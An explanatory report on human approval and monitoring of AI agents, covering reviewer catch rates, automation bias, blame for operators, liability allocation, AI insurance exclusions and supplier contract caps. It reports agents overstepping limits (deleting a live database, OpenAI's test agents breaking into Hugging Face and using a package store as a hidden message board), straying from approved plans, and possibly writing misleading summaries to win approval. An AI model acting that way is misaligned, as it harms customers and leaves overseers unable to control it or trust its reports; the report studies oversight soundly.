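Speed alone sometimes makes review unworkable, as at Knight Capital, where even one-second checks would have taken about 1,500 people. More often, the problem is a sudden burst of actions from an agent that usually takes few. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. A financial company's accounting agent found a corrupted value in a ledger and kept trying to correct it, making more than 15,000 paid requests to other software in under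 an hour at a cost of about $50,000. Approving them at 30 seconds each would have taken at least 125 people, and no company keeps that many on standby to review ledger corrections. But the requests were all part of the same failed repair, so a reviewer asked to approve the first twenty might well have refused the rest.

Agents that act slowly can also lose money. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version of the experiment at the Wall Street Journal lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The pace was slow enough that one clerk could easily have approved every order and price.

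### How long agents run and how often people interrupt

The best public data on how people supervise agents come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers its coding agent, Claude Code, and other companies' agents built on its models. The study measures Claude Code's activity in turns. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

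The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September, although the figure fell somewhat after mid-January. A person could watch every step of a typical turn, but few people would watch for 45 minutes.

Claude Code asks for approval of each action unless the user changes the setting. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and this rose to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving actions to monitoring them, and argues that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters.

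That interpretation is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't show whether people stepped in at the right moments. In about a third of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 per cent they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also sells the agent, and would sell less of it if customers had to approve every action.

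The number of actions to approve probably explains part of the change. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. At one approval a minute, a user would approve 1,200 actions in that time.

People had some involvement in 87 per cent of actions by other companies' agents on the simplest tasks, but only 67 per cent on complex ones such as writing a compiler. Anthropic's first explanation is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. These figures are rougher than the ones for Claude Code, because Claude itself classified the actions and Anthropic can't see what its customers review in their own systems. Software work also made up nearly half the sample, so the results may not apply to shops or banks.

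### Stops that come too late

If people mostly monitor agents, oversight depends largely on whether they can stop an agent in time and undo what it has done. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt doubt both. Someone has to decide beforehand what should trigger an emergency stop, which is difficult when an agent meets situations nobody planned for. Undoing an action requires a safe earlier state to return to, and some actions don't leave one. Gardhouse and colleagues therefore criticise Article 14(4) of the EU's AI Act for assuming that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time, halt it and reverse it. They add that the Act requires developers to design and specify oversight measures but doesn't clearly require deployers to implement them.

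The argument is strongest for single destructive actions like the PocketOS deletion. When harm builds up over time, stopping the agent late still prevents some of it. If someone had stopped the accounting agent after five minutes, the bill would have been about $4,000 instead of $50,000.

OpenAI had twelve days to stop its agents between the first warning and the first recorded action against Hugging Face. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to the cybersecurity tests and saw that agents were using the package store as a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that on-call staff decided the tests did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the package store, OpenAI took it offline and found that they had gained administrator-level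 control of it. The company blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered.

The trigger worked and people responded to it, but they didn't understand what they were looking at. A rule fixed in advance, such as suspending the tests whenever agents communicated with each other without permission, might have helped where a faster stop button would not. Gardhouse and colleagues would reply that nobody at OpenAI had expected agents to do that, but an internal team had seen it happen by late May.

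The PocketOS case also shows that reversal depends on how other companies design their systems. Jake Cooper, who runs the hosting company Railway, told Leib that Railway normally delays deletions, but the agent had used an old route that lacked the delay. Railway has since fixed that route. It also kept its own disaster backups, and it restored the data within 30 minutes of Cooper and PocketOS's founder making contact. The deletion had looked permanent to PocketOS, but for most of the 30-hour disruption the firm apparently only needed to reach the right person. Restoring the data did not recover the working time that the car-rental businesses had lost.

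### Slower agents, batches and fewer checks

A business can make review manageable by slowing the agent down. If the retailer's order system released one cancellation for approval every 40 seconds, a single reviewer who took 30 seconds per check would be busy three-quarters of the time, and requests would not pile up. But this would be too slow when the shop needed to act quickly. Cancelling 300 orders for a dangerous kettle would take three hours and 20 minutes. The delay is worse for coding agents, because each step usually depends on the last. A task with 200 steps would take nearly seven hours if every step waited two minutes for approval. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that oversight on this scale can remove the reason for using an agent.

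Reviewing actions in batches saves more labour. Suppose the order system groups cancellations into batches of 100, and a reviewer checks ten from each batch at 30 seconds per cancellation. The 4,000 cancellations become 40 batches that take five minutes each, so four reviewers can handle them in the hour instead of 34. All of those cancellations were wrong, so the first batch should have revealed the fault. A rarer fault is easier to miss. If five orders in a batch of 100 were wrong, a random sample of ten would include none of them 58 per cent of the time, and even a good reviewer would then miss them.

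Reviewers can also batch actions by the agent's tasks. According to noze, Hugging Face grouped the 17,600 actions in its log into about 6,280 clusters, or slightly under one a minute. One reviewer spending a minute on each cluster would have been busy 97 per cent of the time, so two would have been safer. But Hugging Face grouped the actions afterwards, when it could see how they fitted together. To approve a cluster beforehand, a reviewer would need the agent to set out its next few steps and then keep to them.

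Reviewing only irreversible actions is the option that takes the least staff time. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions, only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, a business whose agents took 10,000 actions a day would have about 80 to check. One person could spend five minutes on each and finish within a working day. Five minutes is enough to look into the context, which a 30-second check rarely allows.

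It is hard to decide which actions belong on the list. In Anthropic's study, Claude made that judgement by looking at each action separately. Cancelling a kettle order looks reversible, but it can't be fully undone once the customer has bought another kettle. A customer-service agent constantly sends messages it can't take back, so its share of irreversible actions would be far higher than 0.8 per cent. A reviewer who saw only deletions, payments and outgoing messages would also have missed much of the damage at Hugging Face, where the agents copied credentials and private code.

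## Whether people who approve actions catch the harmful ones

A business with enough reviewers still depends on them to refuse harmful actions. In an experiment with more than a thousand people, reviewers of a coding agent's commands refused fewer than one dangerous command in seven.

### Anthropic's planted commands

The experiment comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026). Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one ordinary permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text of the request had changed.

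The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic's automatic checker, called auto mode, blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent for commands that appeared early in a session to about 5 per cent for those that appeared after 50 or more requests, while the checker's rate stayed level.

Fatigue may explain only part of that fall. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who clicked through requests quickly may have reached their fiftieth sooner, and may have been careless from the start.

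People also added very little to the checker. They refused only six of the 116 commands it missed, which would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943. If their mistakes had been independent of the checker's, they should have caught about 16. The commands the checker missed seem to have been harder for people to catch as well.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish these results, because it sells Claude Code and was announcing that auto mode would become the default for most individual and team subscribers. It also reports that business customers who use auto mode deliver about 25 per cent more code changes. The testers had less reason to be careful than most programmers because they had no database of their own at risk.

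Anthropic's data from real work provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own settings, and those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work.

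The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) agreed that constant approval requests don't make people safe, but noted that the checker still missed 11 per cent of the commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate results on attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

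### Approving commands and rejecting plans

In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, and Anthropic thinks many of them are clicking by reflex. The approval rate alone doesn't show this, because most commands are harmless. If one command in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent. The planted commands are much better evidence, because the experimenters knew those commands should be refused.

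Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. That rate is too high to be reflexive, so people evidently read the plans. A plan describes the work in ordinary language and arrives at a natural pause, and users are well placed to judge whether it is what they wanted.

The 39 per cent figure does not measure what share of dangerous plans people catch. Anthropic has not reported an experiment that planted dangerous plans for people to review. A programmer may reject a plan because it is too elaborate or solves the wrong problem, and still approve one that puts customers' data at risk.

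An agent can also depart from an approved plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A plan to repair PocketOS's test system is unlikely to have listed deleting the live database. Approving plans therefore works better when preset limits also keep the agent from straying too far from the plan.

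Single commands are often hard to judge, even for someone who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that missing or inadequate user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request had contained too little information. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the file contains.

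Anthropic has interpreted experienced users' greater use of automatic approval as a move towards monitoring. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver work rather than growing trust in the agent.

### Experiments in which people did better

People can do much better than Anthropic's testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans who did not work in software supervise a simulated personal agent through a day of emails and travel. The agent took 18 actions, which were described on screen in plain language. Seven of them, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

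The 34 participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6 per cent of this overreach and allowed 94 per cent of the actions the task required. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. Thirty of them let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was fairly harmless. Excluding that item, they blocked 68 per cent of the overreach.

Yan also tested an automatic reviewer that approved some actions and referred the rest to a person. It referred all seven cases of overreach, but people then approved them 46 per cent of the time. A reviewer that flags every doubtful action gives limited protection if people approve the actions it flags.

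Other participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreach. Their "never" rules blocked every action they covered, but participants set so few of these that they blocked only about 40 per cent of the overreach overall. This is a good reason for a business to set some firm limits before its staff or customers start using an agent.

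Better information also helps reviewers catch harmful actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The request looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

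Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 such requests each, half of them unsafe, and compared four approval screens. People approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt, and 32.5 per cent when the screen showed the user's original instructions and a full history of the agent's steps. They approved 24.2 per cent when the screen also connected those steps and stated their combined effect. Only 20 people used each screen, so the drop from 32.5 to 24.2 per cent could be due to chance.

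The median decision took 33 seconds with the better screen, up from 16 with the ordinary prompt, so a business would need about twice as many reviewers. People also refused 14 per cent of the legitimate requests, up from 8 per cent.

Participants in both experiments had advantages that most people at work don't have. Their only task was to judge requests, they made just 12 or 18 decisions, and between a third and a half of the requests were bad. Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding done and met one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. This is closer to real use, so their results are probably a better guide to what happens when a programmer approves commands all afternoon. The two experiments show how much a business might gain by giving reviewers fewer decisions and better evidence.

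### Ten harmful actions in 10,000

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and a person reviews every action. The table shows how many harmful actions would get through on average at each catch rate.

| Who reviews the actions | Catch rate | Harmful actions stopped | Harmful actions let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 requests | 5% | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Anthropic's testers, overall | 13.6% | 1.4 | 8.6 |
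| Anthropic's testers, early in a session | 17% | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, ordinary prompt | 45% | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Yan's participants, approving each action | 59.6% | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, best screen | 75.8% | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Anthropic's automatic checker | 89% | 8.9 | 1.1 |

These are averages, and with only ten harmful actions the number caught could differ widely from them by chance. If each catch is independent, a reviewer with a 13.6 per cent catch rate has a 23 per cent chance of stopping none of the ten (0.864¹⁰ ≈ 0.23). With a 5 per cent catch rate, the chance is 60 per cent. Even the automatic checker would stop all ten less than a third of the time, and a missed action could be as serious as deleting a database.

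Reviewers also refuse harmless actions. If they refused 3 per cent of all actions, as Claude Code's users do, they would refuse 300 out of 10,000 to stop one or two harmful ones. At the 14 per cent rate for the best screen, they would refuse about 1,400 harmless actions. They would probably become less suspicious once they noticed how few requests were bad, and their catch rate would probably fall too.

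A low catch rate matters less when an agent keeps repeating the same mistake. In the retailer example, all 4,000 cancellations were wrong. A clerk who had a 13.6 per cent chance of noticing each one would have a 95 per cent chance of refusing at least one of the first 20, and could then stop the agent. This assumes that missing one error doesn't make the clerk more likely to miss the next, but a clerk who misunderstood the screen might approve them all.

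PocketOS had no second chance. A reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would have let that single deletion through about six times in seven.

### Automation bias and Green's objection

Psychologists studied automation bias, the tendency to defer to machines, long before AI agents existed. It can lead a person to fail to act because the machine gave no warning, or to follow the machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it. Green (2021) reviews this research in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and reports that training reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. Explaining how a system reached its answer can make people trust wrong answers more.

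London police who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. The EU's AI Act requires people who oversee high-risk systems to be aware of automation bias, but this research suggests awareness won't be enough.

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, and an agency can avoid that restriction by having an official sign off on the results. Others leave the official free to disagree with the algorithm. The most demanding call for "meaningful" human involvement but don't define it precisely.

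Letting people override an algorithm helps only if they override it in the right cases. Green cites American judges whose discretion added new errors. They often rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and they were often harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same risk score.

Green also objects that a weak human check makes it easier to adopt a bad system. Officials who would not let an unreliable algorithm decide alone may accept it once a person has the final say. He thinks they should improve the algorithm or stop using it. A retailer might make the same mistake by letting an agent cancel any order because a clerk approves each cancellation.

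Green acknowledges contrary evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an evaluation found that child welfare staff overrode many errors by a tool that helped decide which families to investigate. The systems he studied also differ from most agents. It is hard to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but a competent programmer who reads a command carefully can often see that it will delete a database. People should therefore be able to check some agents' actions better than they check predictions, provided they read the actions.

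Green would keep people involved but put more of the burden on the institution. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify its use in writing, provide evidence that any human oversight works, and get public approval. Public approval would be excessive for a kettle shop's order desk. But before counting human approval as a safeguard, regulators could sensibly ask a business for evidence that its reviewers catch errors.

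### Whether oversight wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi go further than Green, arguing that current agents make people worse at supervising them ("oversight degrades the overseer"). Two of the three work at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into in July.

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" argues that when a machine handles the routine work, its operator still has to handle the rare emergencies but loses the practice that would prepare them to do so. Similarly, a programmer who has an agent write all the code may gradually lose the knowledge needed to spot a bad command.

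Mitchell and colleagues also describe how training could make the problem worse. Developers often treat people's approval as a sign that a model has done well. If tired users approve whatever comes with a short, confident summary, training may produce agents that write such summaries and leave out awkward details.

This is a position paper with no new experiment. The drop from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's experiment fits the claim that approving actions tires people within a session, but it doesn't show whether people lose skill over months. Much of the evidence for a loss of skill comes from other uses of AI, such as a study that found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The effect on training is plausible, but the paper presents it only as a potential problem.

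Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies. The table gives an example of each.

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation |
| Better-chosen decisions | The agent finishes a unit of work and presents all its changes together |
| Monitoring of reviewers | The business plants known errors and counts how many reviewers catch |
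| Training and practice | Staff regularly do the task without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take compulsory breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Job design | Reviewers have the right expertise and gain nothing from approving |

An inspector could run the same test by planting errors in a recruiter's queue, and Anthropic's experiment was a large version of it. Mitchell and colleagues admit that the test is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may use the results to judge staff instead of improving the job.

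They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine gives people results to assess, whereas people using an agent have to authorise actions during a long task. They partly accept another objection, that better tools will solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues' experiment partly supports this objection, because better evidence reduced unsafe approvals. But the experiment lasted about 20 minutes, and better tools won't stop reviewers from tiring over a full shift.

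### When the approver takes the blame

An approval step that seldom prevents harm still records a person as having approved each action. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how, after an accident, a human operator with limited control over an automated system can take the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. The term "moral crumple zone" refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

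One of her examples is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the backup driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking and relied on Vasquez to brake, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019). When Volvo simulated the crash 20 times with its own system, the car avoided Herzberg 17 times.

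The NTSB, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and failure to deal with "automation complacency". Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as TTNews' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty* reported.

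Vasquez was partly to blame, since she could have watched the road and braked. But Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly, and had removed a safeguard that didn't depend on her attention. Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

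Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on its manufacturer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and the public learned of the accidents only after months of investigation. Elish is writing about public blame, not legal liability, though she expects one to influence the other.

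The legal risk depends on who approves the action. If a retailer's night clerk approves a wrong cancellation, the retailer will usually have to compensate the customer, but it may discipline or dismiss the clerk. A shopper using a personal agent has no employer to cover the loss. Even if the screen left out the detail that mattered, pressing "approve" may make a payment authorised under payment law, and a supplier facing a product liability claim may argue that the shopper was at fault for approving.

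A business may also use approvals in its defence. In a negligence case, the retailer could point out that a trained clerk had approved every cancellation. The court should ask how many requests the clerk had to handle, what the screen showed and whether the clerk could refuse without getting into trouble. The defence would be much stronger if the retailer had already tested its clerks with planted errors and they had caught most of them.

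## Who can prevent the harm and who can pay for it

The programmers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so most prevention has to happen earlier, when a developer trains a model and a deployer decides what the agent is allowed to access. Whether the law should make developers or deployers liable depends partly on which of them can prevent more harm for less money. It also depends on which can pay for the harm that still occurs, and that may be a different company.

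### What each party controls

| Party | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, safety tests, updates, default settings, and knowledge of failures at all its customers | Retraining a model that misreads stock records |
| Deployer | Permissions, connections to other systems, preset limits, supervision and backups | Capping how many orders the agent may cancel |
| User | The goal, access to personal accounts, and approval settings | Giving a shopping agent a prepaid card instead of a bank login |

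The PocketOS deletion mostly involved the deployer's controls. IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) points to human design choices, such as giving the agent too much access. A deployer can restrict that access without knowing how the model works.

But a deployer knows little about how the model fails elsewhere. If an agent cancels orders whenever a stock figure is blank, each shop sees one odd event, while a developer that receives reports from 200 shops can see the pattern. The agent may also change after testing, so a shop that tested it in January may be running a different model by June. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper, says the agent "is not fixed at the moment of delegation" and treats this as a basic feature of delegating to AI.

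Some controls could belong to either company. A developer could supply its agent with a cancellation cap turned on by default, but each shop would still have to set the limit.

### How AI agents differ from human ones

Economists and lawyers have long studied what goes wrong when one person, the principal, hands work to another, the agent. Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University, applies their ideas to AI in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) and finds four familiar problems. The agent may have information that the principal lacks. It has to interpret incomplete instructions, such as an order to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a shopping website. It may serve somebody else's interests, and it may pass the work to other agents that the principal never chose.

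The third problem, loyalty, matters most for developers. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) warns that an agent may be disloyal to its user if the developer's instructions outrank the user's. It adds that a court might hold developers liable if they hide whom an agent works for.

Employers use incentives, monitoring and penalties to get employees to act carefully. A night clerk who hopes for a bonus and fears dismissal has reasons to be careful even when nobody is watching. Kolt points out that an AI agent has no wages to lose. Developers could try to train agents to value money, but an agent with its own financial interests might put them ahead of its user's. Using a second AI agent to monitor the first may not help either, because both may have the same faults.

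Kolt also thinks incentives address the wrong problem. Human agents often cause harm because they want something different from their principals, whereas AI agents often lack the competence for an unfamiliar task. That explanation fits the cancelled orders well but not the Hugging Face intrusion, in which OpenAI's agents competently did something their operator had not wanted.

In both cases, the threat of damages can influence only the people and companies behind the agent. Copying agency law too closely could weaken that influence, because a principal is less likely to be liable for an agent it controls less. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that operators could then avoid liability "by failing to control the AI programs they operate".

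Kolt would instead divide liability according to each party's ability to prevent the harm and to pay for it. Both criteria are sensible, but in the case of the cancelled orders, a different company best meets each one. The retailer can prevent most of the loss with a cap, while the model company is more likely to be able to pay £200,000.

### Working out the cheapest prevention

Under Learned Hand's test, a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. When two companies can act, the test has to compare combinations of precautions, because one company's precaution changes how much loss the other's prevents. The figures below are invented.

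If 1,000 shops use the same model and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of a night like the retailer's, their customers' expected loss is £2 million a year (1,000 × 0.01 × £200,000). A cap of 100 cancellations an hour would cost each shop £500 a year and reduce the loss on such a night from £200,000 to £5,000. The developer could halve the chance of such a night by spending £400,000 a year on retraining.

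A second fault causes harm more slowly. The agent wrongly cancels 20 of a shop's orders a night, too few to reach the cap, and nobody notices for 30 nights. By then customers have lost £30,000. If each shop has a 10 per cent chance of this in a year, the expected loss across all the shops is £3 million. The developer could make the agent flag doubtful cancellations for £400,000 a year, and each shop could pay a manager £900 a year to read the flagged ones for ten minutes every morning. With both precautions, the fault would be found after three nights. Neither would help alone, because someone has to read the flags, and without them the manager would have to check hundreds of cancellations.

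The table adds the yearly cost of the precautions to the expected loss that remains.

| Who acts | Fast fault | Slow fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | £2,000,000 | £3,000,000 |
| Developer only | £1,400,000 | £3,400,000 |
| Shops only | £550,000 | £3,900,000 |
| Both | £925,000 | £1,600,000 |

With the fast fault, only the shops should act. Retraining costs £400,000 and would save £1 million if the shops had no caps, but it saves only £25,000 once they have them. The best rule is therefore to make the shops liable. If only the developer were liable, a shop would gain nothing by paying for a cap. The developer could require caps in its contracts, but it would have to check that 1,000 shops kept them switched on.

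Both precautions are necessary against the slow fault, but a company that bears none of the loss has no reason to act. Sharing the loss therefore works better than making one side bear all of it. The two precautions together reduce the expected loss by £2,700 a year for each shop. If the developer bears half the loss, it saves £1,350 per shop by spending £400, and the shop saves £1,350 by spending £900. Any developer share between about 15 and 66 per cent gives both companies a reason to act, as long as each expects the other to act too. Fault liability could have the same effect by making whichever company skipped its precaution pay, but a court would need to know what the precautions cost.

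Who should act depends heavily on the figures. If retraining cost £100,000 and removed 99 per cent of the fast fault, the total would fall to £120,000, and the developer should act instead of the shops.

### When the loss is larger than the defendant's assets

These calculations assume that whoever is liable can pay. A retailer that is a limited company worth £40,000 can't pay its customers more than that, however much they lose. Its expected payment is £400 a year (0.01 × £40,000). A cap would cost £500 and reduce this payment to £50, saving the retailer only £350. The retailer would save money by skipping the cap, even though it would reduce the expected loss to customers by £1,950.

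On these figures, the same is true of any retailer worth less than £55,000. Economists call such a defendant "judgment-proof". Many owners would pay for the cap anyway, because they don't want to lose their business. But stricter liability would give them no extra reason to, since a company with £40,000 loses the same amount whether it owes £200,000 or £2 million.

Developers can also be unable to pay damages. If a faulty update made the agents at all 1,000 shops fail on the same night, the loss would be £200 million, more than most start-ups could pay.

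### What insurers exclude and what they sell

Insurance could pay what the defendant can't, but insurers are removing some of the cover businesses already have. Most business policies used to cover losses from AI because they didn't mention it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes them.

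| Form | Type of policy | Harm it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

The second form, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI to cover any trained system that can "create content or responses", including code. This definition would almost certainly include an agent built on a language model.

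Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that insurers worry AI can turn one mistake into thousands of identical claims, and that they have little loss history to set prices from. An insurer covering the 1,000 shops would expect ten claims a year, costing £2 million. If the shops' faults were independent, it would hardly ever receive more than 20 claims in a year. But if one update could make every agent fail at once, the insurer would need access to £200 million. With preset caps, the same failure would cost £5 million, so caps make agents easier to insure as well as safer.

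The new exclusions make little difference to the retailer, because general liability policies usually don't cover purely financial losses. To cover those, the retailer would need a policy for professional errors. These policies are changing too: the law firm Fenwick reports in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* that some insurers are refusing to cover AI output while others are adding explicit cover. A business with several policies may find that each excludes a different part of the same loss.

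How far the exclusions have spread is unclear. The insurance broker Gallagher says in *What construction companies should know* that the broadest form is "beginning to appear" on policies. George Lewin-Smith predicted that 95 per cent of insurers would use the exclusions immediately, but he co-founded Testudo, which sells replacement cover. Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that most companies haven't bought policies specifically for AI. She also has a commercial interest, because her company hopes to sell insurers the evidence they need to price the risk.

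Some insurance policies now cover agents directly. From 1 January 2027, Cowbell will offer American businesses a policy that applies when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or fails to stay within set controls. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), the policy may cover money the agent has lost and the cost of correcting its output. The liability claims listed are for discrimination, copyright or trademark infringement, injury and property damage. A retailer would have to ask whether the policy also covered claims from customers who paid £50 more for a kettle.

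Testudo's policy seems a better fit because it covers other people's financial losses from errors in AI output. Independent Agent reports that the policy is for businesses using a supplier's AI, and that Testudo does not yet insure developers or firms that customise models. Coalition, a cyber insurer, opposes separate AI policies and is adding explicit AI cover to its existing ones, according to Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026). Much of that cover is for companies that provide technology or professional services.

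The start-up Harbor plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk with its own money. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor has raised $10 million. That would cover 50 losses of $200,000 each if Harbor spent none of it on staff or software.

### How supplier contracts limit damages

A retailer without insurance might try to recover its loss from the model company, but their contract will probably prevent it from recovering much. The contract-rating company TermScout found that 88 per cent of AI suppliers cap their own liability, compared with 81 per cent of online software suppliers generally, according to a table published by State of AI. AI suppliers also promise less about quality. Law Journal Newsletters (2025) reports from TermScout's data that 17 per cent of AI contracts guarantee that the product matches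 its documentation, compared with 42 per cent for online software.

Reworked says major AI suppliers typically cap damages at the previous 12 months' fees and exclude consequential losses, which are the further losses that follow from a failure. Under such a cap, a retailer paying £200 a month could recover at most £2,400 of its £200,000 loss, or 1.2 per cent. It might not recover even that if a court treated the compensation it owed customers as a consequential loss.

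Terms for coding agents can be harsher. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) found that Replit, Cursor and JetBrains require users to compensate them for certain claims, so the customer may have to pay the supplier. Anthropic limits its total liability to the amount the customer paid or $100, whichever is greater. OpenAI protects business customers against some claims over output, but not if they switched off or ignored the relevant safety features, which gives them a reason to leave those features on.

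Caps also weaken the incentive to prevent harm. In the slow-fault example, a developer that could owe each shop no more than £2,400 would expect to pay at most £240 a year per shop. Flagging doubtful cancellations costs £400 per shop, so the developer would save money by leaving the flags out, even if the law made it responsible for half the loss.

Consumers have more protection than businesses against unfair contract terms. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) found potentially unfair clauses in generative AI contracts under EU consumer law. A British court can also refuse to enforce an unreasonable liability cap in one business's standard terms with another, but this protection may not apply if Californian law governs the contract. In *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions*, the law firm Foley & Lardner advises manufacturers to negotiate realistic caps and audit rights. Manufacturers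 usually have more bargaining power to do this than a small shop.

### Making somebody able to pay

If the retailer has only £40,000 and no insurance, and its supplier's liability is capped at £2,400, at most £42,400 is available for 4,000 customers. Each would get at most £10.60 of the £50 they lost, and probably less, because insolvency costs and any secured lenders are paid first.

One solution is compulsory insurance. Since 1931, Britain has required motorists to insure against injuring other people, so an injured pedestrian doesn't depend on the driver's savings. Insurance could also restore the incentive to take precautions. If an insurer charged twice the expected loss, a shop would pay £4,000 a year without a cap and £100 with one, so even the smallest retailer would buy the cap.

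This works only if the insurer can check that the cap exists and knows how much it reduces losses. Otherwise, the insurer might charge every shop the same, which would remove the incentive, or refuse to insure agents at all. If insurance were compulsory, a shop that couldn't get it couldn't legally use an agent, so insurers would in effect decide who may use one. That seems excessive for an order desk, where the law could simply require the £500 cap. Compulsory insurance makes more sense for agents that manage other people's savings or could injure someone, because no simple limit would prevent most of the harm.

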